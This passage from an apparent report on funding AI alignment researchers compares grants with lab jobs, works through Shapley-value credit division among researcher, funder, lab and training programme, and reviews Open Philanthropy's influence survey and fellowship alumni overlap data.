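Typical alignment grants aren't much like a Hughes appointment. Logan Smith's funding came six months at a time, and a researcher who must reapply twice a year has good reason to avoid a project that will look like a failure for the first nine months. But the Long-Term Future Fund kept paying Alexander Turner when he moved from side effects to steering, and that kind of flexibility seems to have helped the Hughes investigators. A permanent job on a lab team that tolerates failed experiments might offer more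 security than the grants did, but less say over the topic. So the finding supports long-term funding that allows for failure, which either a funder or a lab could provide.

### Lone inventors and teams

In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, Singh and Fleming (2010) used US patents to test whether working alone produces both more failures and more breakthroughs. They argue that collaboration improves both ends of the distribution. Colleagues weed out bad ideas, which reduces the number of very poor inventions, and they bring more knowledge to combine, which makes an extremely successful one more likely. If they are right, this weakens the case for funding solitary researchers in the hope that they produce more of the rare big successes, even if they produce less on average.

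This counts against the romantic picture of the independent researcher, but it doesn't settle how a funder should spend its money. A team costs more than one person, so the funder needs the rate of breakthroughs per person or per dollar. Suppose a team of four has an 8% chance of a breakthrough and a lone researcher has a 3% chance. Four people working separately would have an 11.5% chance of producing at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.97⁴), which is better than the team's chance. If the lone researcher's chance were 1%, the four would have only a 3.9% chance, and the team would do better.

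A later paper, *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, disputes the general rule, arguing that whether teams do better depends on how far an invention can be broken down into parts. A team has an obvious advantage when people can work on the parts separately, but adding colleagues may not help much when one person has to keep the whole problem in mind. Training autoencoders on a large model looks like the first kind of problem, since one group can improve the training while another examines the features. Working out what it means for a system to have a goal looks more like the second, though nobody has tested this for alignment research.

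Patents are also an odd proxy for alignment work, since ideas that fail early usually never reach a patent application. Independent researchers don't always work alone, either. The September 2023 sparse autoencoder paper had five authors, four of whom had grants, and they worked as a team. The patent study may give funders a better reason to pay independent researchers to work together than to send them all to labs.

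### How the workplace and freedom can both matter

The findings on new professors, star analysts and inventors favour the workplace, mainly because people are more productive with good colleagues and more help. The Hughes study favours freedom, and so, less clearly, does the fall in novelty among AI researchers who join companies. These findings are compatible because an employer can make a project go much better once it starts and also make some projects less likely to start.

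Suppose a researcher has an idea that would be worth 2 units if she pursued it on a grant and 8 if she pursued it with a lab's engineers and computers. She can certainly pursue it on a grant, but at the lab she needs permission, and without it she does other work worth 1 unit.

| Chance that the lab lets her pursue the idea | Expected value at the lab | Value on a grant |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.3 | 2 |
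| 50% | 4.5 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 2 |

The lab is the better place to pursue an idea unless the chance of permission is below about 14%, so freedom matters only for ideas a lab would almost certainly turn down. For an idea that needs no special equipment and is worth perhaps 3 units at a lab, the lab is better only if it gives permission at least half the time. The case for independence is therefore strongest for conceptual work and weakest for experiments on large models.

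The balance also changes as a project develops. Cunningham and his co-authors could test sparse autoencoders cheaply and with little outside support, but applying the method to much larger models required a lab's money and engineers. A researcher who starts alone and then joins a lab may benefit from independence early on and from the lab's resources later, when each is most useful. But the same career could also suggest that a lab should have hired her sooner.

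### Researchers who turned down a lab offer

A study of selective colleges could help to separate those explanations. Their graduates earn more, but these colleges admit students who would probably have earned more wherever they went. Dale and Krueger (2002), in *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, matched students who had applied to, and been accepted by, similar colleges but had chosen differently. Admissions officers see essays and references that economists don't, so if the same colleges accepted two students, the officers probably judged them to be about equally promising. The applications also show how ambitious each student was.

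Using two surveys of American students, the economists found that those who went to more selective colleges earned about the same as seemingly comparable students who went to less selective ones. The exception was students from low-income families, who earned more if they went to a more selective college. In the 1999 version of the study, students who had attended colleges with higher tuition also earned more later. The result therefore depends on what we mean by a better college, and a similar study of labs should probably treat a lab's prestige and its computing power separately.

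For alignment, an evaluator would look for people who were offered similar work at similar labs in the same year, some of whom accepted and some of whom stayed independent. Suppose we have records on 100 former grantees and their output over the next five years.

| Group | People | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Had a lab offer and accepted it | 36 | 9 |
| Had a lab offer and stayed independent | 4 | 7 |
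| Had no lab offer and stayed independent | 60 | 3 |

The 36 lab researchers averaged 9 units and the 64 independent ones averaged 3.25, so in a simple comparison, working at a lab appears to add 5.75 units. Among people with an offer, the gap is only 2 units. Most of the apparent benefit arose because labs made offers to stronger researchers.

The estimate of 2 depends on four people, and they may be unusual. Bet On It's *Hoxby vs. Dale-Krueger on the Selectivity Premium* quotes the economist Caroline Hoxby's harsh critique of the college study. One reason to be wary of the method is that most students who get into a more selective college go there, so those who don't may have reasons that also affect their earnings. A researcher might turn down a lab because she has a promising idea that needs little computing power. She would then do unusually well alone, and the comparison would understate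 what a lab would add for the others. If she turned it down because she was exhausted, the comparison would overstate it. An evaluator would have to ask people for their reasons, ideally when they make the decision.

The comparison also starts only at the lab offer. If Ana got her offer because of what she did on her grant, comparing her with someone who declined a similar offer can show whether she should have joined the lab at that point. It can't show whether the grant was worth making, or how the 60 people without offers would have done at a lab. To compare the grant with a lab job from the start, the evaluator would need people who turned down a lab offer before their first grant, and there can't have been many of them in 2019.

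Output would still be hard to compare because some work at the labs is unpublished and the people to compare are hard to identify. Labs know whom they made offers to and who declined, but they have little reason to release the names. A funder could identify some of these people by asking every applicant, in confidence, about current and past job offers. Asking again each year would add those who receive an offer during a grant and decide to stay independent.

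## Dividing credit among researcher, funder, training programme and lab

When a researcher needs both a grant and a lab to get a result, the funder can truthfully claim that there would have been less research without its money, and the lab can make the same claim about its engineers. A reader who adds the two claims together may count the same research twice.

### Why the claims add up to too much

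Suppose a researcher could get a grant, a job at a lab, or both. The researcher would produce 2 units of useful research with neither, 6 with only the grant, 8 with only the lab job, and 12 with both. Without the researcher, the grant and the lab would produce nothing.

The usual measure of one party's contribution is its marginal effect, which is how much research would be lost if that party were removed and everyone else stayed in place.

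| Party removed | Research that remains | Marginal effect |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 12 |
| G | 8 | 4 |
| L | 6 | 6 |

The three effects are each correct, but they sum to 22 even though there are only 12 units of research. Of the 12 units, 2 need only R, 4 need R and the grant, and 6 need R and the lab. The 4 units that need the grant disappear if we remove either R or the grant, so both get credit for all 4. Likewise, R and the lab both get credit for the 6 units that need the lab. The sum therefore counts 10 units twice, which brings the total from 12 to 22.

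Under the alumni rule, a funder can claim credit for papers it had nothing to do with. Here, each party claims only what would have been lost without it, but the claims still add up to more than the total value of the work.

The total credit can also be too low. Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If either man would have invented it without the other, each had a marginal effect of zero, so neither gets any credit. The two sparse autoencoder papers of autumn 2023 may be a milder case. If both teams would have reached their shared result alone, neither made much difference to whether the field had it.

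### Six orders of joining

The Shapley value is a method from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group produces among its members. We suppose that the parties join a project one at a time, and we measure what each adds when it joins. That amount depends on who is already there, so we work it out for every possible order and credit each party with its average.

| Order of joining | R adds | G adds | L adds |
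|---|---|---|---|
| R, G, L | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| R, L, G | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| G, R, L | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| L, R, G | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| G, L, R | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| L, G, R | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 12 | 18 |
| Average (total ÷ 6) | 7 | 2 | 3 |

In the third row, the grant comes first and adds nothing, because there's nobody to spend it. R then raises the total from 0 to 6, and the lab raises it from 6 to 12. Every row adds up to 12, so the averages do too.

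This example allows a shortcut because the grant adds 4 units to R's work with or without the lab, and the lab adds 6 with or without the grant. R keeps the 2 units R would produce alone, splits the 4 equally with the grant, and splits the 6 equally with the lab.

### Adding a training programme

Suppose R also went through a training programme. Four parties can be ordered in 24 ways, but the result depends mostly on what the programme did for R.

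If the training programme made no difference, it gets nothing and the other shares stay the same. If R couldn't have done any of this research without the training, R and the programme were equally necessary, so each gets 4⅓ units. The grant's share falls to 1⅓ and the lab's to 2, because what each added is now split three ways instead of two.

Suppose instead that the programme and the grant were substitutes, so that either one would have given R the same time to work and having both added nothing. Removing just one of them loses nothing, so each has a marginal effect of zero, but the Shapley value gives each two-thirds of a unit.

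It can be hard to tell which of these descriptions fits a real programme. In the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Ryan Kidd of MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". That may well be true, but Apollo's founders, and perhaps its first funders, could make the same claim. Programmes can also help without changing what a researcher can do. Another commenter pointed out that selective programmes save employers some of the work of finding and assessing candidates, and Thomas-Walters agreed that this was a real service.

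### Sempere's case for Shapley values

Sempere thinks charities and donors should use Shapley values partly because they can choose worse projects if they judge by marginal effects. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Together they could pay for a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit. Or each could pay for a separate $1,000 project worth 10.

If both donors choose the joint project, each has a marginal effect of 15, because the project needs both donations. If they choose separate projects, each has a marginal effect of 10. Donors who maximise their marginal effect will therefore choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so donors who maximise Shapley value will make the better choice and fund the separate projects.

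The Shapley value also has four properties that seem reasonable in a division of credit:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Parties that contribute equally get equal shares.
- A party that never adds anything gets nothing.
- If a project has two parts, a party's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.

No other division has all four properties. Sempere suggests that the third could be derived from the others, but dividing the total equally among the parties satisfies only the other three. In the first example, an equal split would give the grant 4 units even if it had made no difference to R.

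Averaging over orders of arrival also removes an incentive to arrive late. A donor who waits until everyone else has paid could otherwise claim that the last $1,000 made the project happen. Similarly, a lab that hires a researcher whose method is nearly finished could treat everything before the hire as background and claim credit for the whole improvement that followed.

Sempere also applies the method to hiring. Suppose a job produces 100 units of benefit, and three equally qualified people who would otherwise be idle apply. Removing any one applicant changes nothing, so each has a marginal effect of zero and the employer has one of 100. The Shapley value gives the employer 75 and each applicant about 8.3. With seven applicants, the employer's share rises to 87.5. (Sempere gives 85.7 for seven applicants, but that is the figure for six.)

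If many people could do a lab job equally well, most of the credit for the work goes to whoever created the job, and very little goes to a training programme that supplied one of the candidates.

### Who counts as a party

The shares change when someone redraws the boundaries between the parties, even if nobody does anything differently. Suppose the lab consists of a research team and a computing group, and R needs both to get the lab's 6 units. If we count the team and the group as separate parties, those 6 units split three ways. R then gets 6 units instead of 7, and the lab's two halves get 4 between them instead of 3.

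Sempere acknowledges this problem with an example in which an Indian state government spends $60 million on vaccinating 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If the government is counted as one party, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at a cost of $0.40 each. If the government is counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000 vaccinations and its cost rises to $2.20 each. The charity still looks much cheaper than the government, whose cost is about $17 to $18 per vaccination either way, but that won't hold in every case.

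There isn't an obvious way to count the parties behind an alignment grant. The fund's donors, its managers and the established researchers who vouched for the applicant could all have been necessary. If the fund counts as one party and the lab as a dozen teams, their shares aren't comparable.

### Values that nobody can observe

The calculation also needs numbers that no record contains. Three parties can form seven groups, and we observe only what all three produced together. In the example, the three groups without R produce nothing, but someone still has to guess what R would have produced alone, with only the grant, and with only the lab.

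Calculating the grant's marginal effect requires only one of those guesses, R's output with only the lab. If R would have produced 5 units alone instead of 2, the grant's Shapley value would fall from 2 to 1.5, while its marginal effect would still be 4. Shapley values require more guesses as parties are added, since four parties can form 15 groups and ten can form 1,023. Sempere built an online calculator because working out the values by hand is tedious, but users still have to supply the guesses.

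### Choosing the next grant

Even if the numbers were known, the Shapley value could mislead a funder choosing what to pay for. Suppose the lab will hire R whatever happens, and the fund can either give R the grant or spend the same money publishing data it already holds, which would be worth 3 units and need nobody else. The field gets 12 units if the fund makes the grant and 11 (8 + 3) if it publishes the data, so the grant is the better choice. The grant's marginal effect is 4 units, more than the data's 3, but its Shapley value is only 2, so a fund comparing Shapley values would publish the data instead.

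Alice would face the same problem if Bob had already paid for half of the joint project. Her money would then produce 15 units there and 10 elsewhere, so she should join him. One answer is to treat Bob's donation as part of the situation, since he has nothing left to decide. Alice is then the only party, and her Shapley value equals her marginal effect. This is reasonable, but anyone using Shapley values for decisions must first work out whose choices are still open.

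Dividing credit can also mislead funders when they are substitutes for each other. Suppose a fund can support either a strong applicant, who would add 3 units of research, or a weaker one, who would add 1. Another funder will almost certainly support the strong applicant if this fund doesn't, while the weaker one has no other prospects. If we count only the two funders as parties, each gets 1.5 units of credit for the strong applicant. That is more than the 1 unit this fund would get for supporting the weaker applicant, even though its money would add almost nothing to the strong applicant's research. This is a real risk when several funders see the same applications, as many now do.

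In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim (2023) defended Shapley values, arguing that funders who count only their own marginal effects will try to get others to pay instead of cooperating with them. In the discussion of the post, he conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool but still thought the problem was real. He said that telling funders to estimate counterfactuals better didn't explain how they should cooperate.

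Commenters worked through an example that shows what each side gets right. In a version adapted to research, three funders could each pay for a separate attempt at the same method. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success and costs as much as 2 units of research elsewhere. The first success is worth 8 units, and further successes add nothing.

- A funder that takes the other two attempts for granted sees a one-in-eight chance that only its own will succeed. That is worth 1 unit, less than the cost. If all three reason this way, nobody tries.
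- Three attempts have a seven-in-eight chance of at least one success, which is worth 7 units. Each funder's Shapley share is about 2.3, more than the cost, so all three go ahead. The net gain is 1 unit.
- If the funders plan together, they'll see that either one or two attempts give a net gain of 2 units, and choose one of those plans.

The best approach here is to compare whole plans, which doesn't require anyone to divide the credit. Different decisions therefore call for different measures.

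| Decision | Measure | In the first example |
|---|---|---|
| A fund decides whether to pay R, whom the lab will hire anyway | Marginal effect of the grant | 4 |
| A fund and a lab plan R's career together | Total output of each plan, minus its cost | Output of 2, 6, 8 or 12 |
| R, the fund and the lab publish figures that readers will add up | Shapley value | 7, 2 and 3 |

The lab's Shapley value is higher than the grant's, but neither figure includes costs, so the comparison doesn't show that lab jobs are a better use of money. If the grant cost $100,000 and the lab spent $1 million on R, the grant would have produced far more credit per dollar.

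### What people say influenced them

A funder can ask researchers what helped them instead of estimating all these quantities. Open Philanthropy did this in 2020 with people who were doing or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future. Many of them worked on risks from AI, on biosecurity, or on building the effective altruism community.

Open Philanthropy surveyed only people it had invited. Its staff asked advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers seemed likely to do a lot of good, and whom they had first noticed or come to think more highly of since mid-2017. Some of the advisers worked at organisations covered in the survey. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, a very high rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Respondents could take $200 for their time or have it donated.

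Open Philanthropy turned the answers into four measures of influence:

1. Respondents listed anything since their teens that had increased the good they expected to do, then chose the four most important factors. Staff counted how often each one appeared among these choices.
2. Staff also counted how many people mentioned each influence anywhere in their answers to the open questions.
3. Respondents rated 34 named organisations, written works and discussion platforms. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative scores for things that had hindered them.
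4. Finally, respondents picked the three of those 34 that had helped them most.

The first two measures come from open questions, and the other two from questions that prompted respondents with a list. The list made a big difference to the rankings. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second with a list and 13th or 15th without one. Local effective altruism groups came fourth or seventh with a list and first or tied for first without one.

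Individuals were inconsistent too. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one of the listed kinds of influence as a top factor but later gave a higher rank to one they hadn't named. The list may have reminded people of help they had forgotten. It may also have led some to name organisations they liked.

Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking because it had run the survey, could see who gave each answer, and couldn't tell how much respondents were crediting it for funding other organisations on the list. A former fellow who gives one point to a fellowship and another to its funder may be counting the same help twice.

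Every measure except the count of mentions gives each influence a share of a total, so staff sometimes had to divide the credit for a single answer. When a respondent named coaching from 80,000 Hours, staff gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the coach. That split matches the Shapley value if neither could have helped without the other. If another coach would have done just as well, the organisation should get more than half.

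As with the invented lab, the shares also depended on who was eligible for credit. Among the 34 listed influences, organisations received 60% to 70% of the reported impact. When staff included conversations with particular people, organisations received roughly 40% and individuals 30%, though these two figures use only the top-factor measure.

Some of the figures gave more weight to respondents whose careers Open Philanthropy and its advisers considered more valuable. OpenAI did much better on these than on the unweighted figures, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. Such a survey may favour labs, since people are less likely to overlook their current employer than a small grant from several years earlier.

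Open Philanthropy recommended giving all four measures about equal weight. No listed influence received more than 10% of the points on the rating scale, so an organisation that claims most of the credit for its alumni's careers probably claims more than those alumni would give it. But the points measure how helpful people found something, which can differ from its marginal effect. Someone might rate a fellowship highly even if another would have helped as much.

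Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, warned that the survey was "primarily data about success stories". It has survivorship bias because it contains very little about people who started towards this work and then turned away. Rose also thought most of the influences it captured happened between 2015 and 2018. That was before MATS existed and before the Long-Term Future Fund made most of its grants, so the survey can't show how much credit either deserves for later careers.

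### Fellows whom several programmes can claim

Credit can be counted twice when a researcher has attended more than one training programme. Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 139, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done others both before and after.

If every programme counted each of its alumni once, the programmes would together claim 647 people at least 799 times (647 + 80 + 72). Claims by grantmakers, universities and labs would add to that total. The true overlap is probably larger, because Clay thinks people are much less likely to list their less competitive fellowships on LinkedIn. A single programme can also count someone twice if it adds up its cohorts. One commenter reported that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS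 before.

The order of the fellowships also matters. At ERA, 20.2% of alumni went on to another fellowship and 9.5% had done one earlier, while at MATS 6.9% went on to another and 15.1% had done one earlier. Giving all the credit to the last programme before a job will therefore favour MATS over programmes like ERA, while giving it all to the first will favour ERA.

A Shapley calculation would avoid favouring either position, but it would require knowing what each person would have done with only one of the two fellowships. Some may have needed both. Others may have taken the second mainly because it paid them while they looked for work, as one commenter on Clay's post wondered.

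In the study of its 2022 alignment course, BlueDot is more careful about what a programme can claim. Of the 342 people offered a place, 123 were later working roughly full-time on AI safety, 105 more than at the start. Only 20 of those 105 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believed most of the 20 wouldn't be in the field without the course. It said the course had sped up the progress of the other 85. These are BlueDot's own judgements, based partly on what its alumni told it, but by separating the two groups it avoids implying that the course brought all 105 people into the field.

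Clay's dataset doesn't yet give a full count of fellows who joined labs. In reply to a commenter, he provisionally estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. The figure is therefore much narrower than the share of fellows whom labs hired, omitting many of the people a training programme would most like to claim. It also doesn't show whether the fellowships increased or reduced the number of people who took these jobs, since some of the 30 might have joined a lab anyway.

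Clay acknowledges that the dataset doesn't resolve this. He calls counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" and hopes somebody will help him work out how many people would have entered AI safety without a given fellowship and how much each fellowship added to a person's prospects.

His figures also do not apply directly to independent researchers on grants. Fellowships usually come with a mentor and a fixed end date, and several of the nine programmes prepare people for work in policy or governance. Some people belong to both groups, such as Hoagy Cunningham, who had a MATS fellowship and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Finding out how common this is among grantees would require matching the fund's records, including its unpublished grants, with the fellowships' alumni lists.
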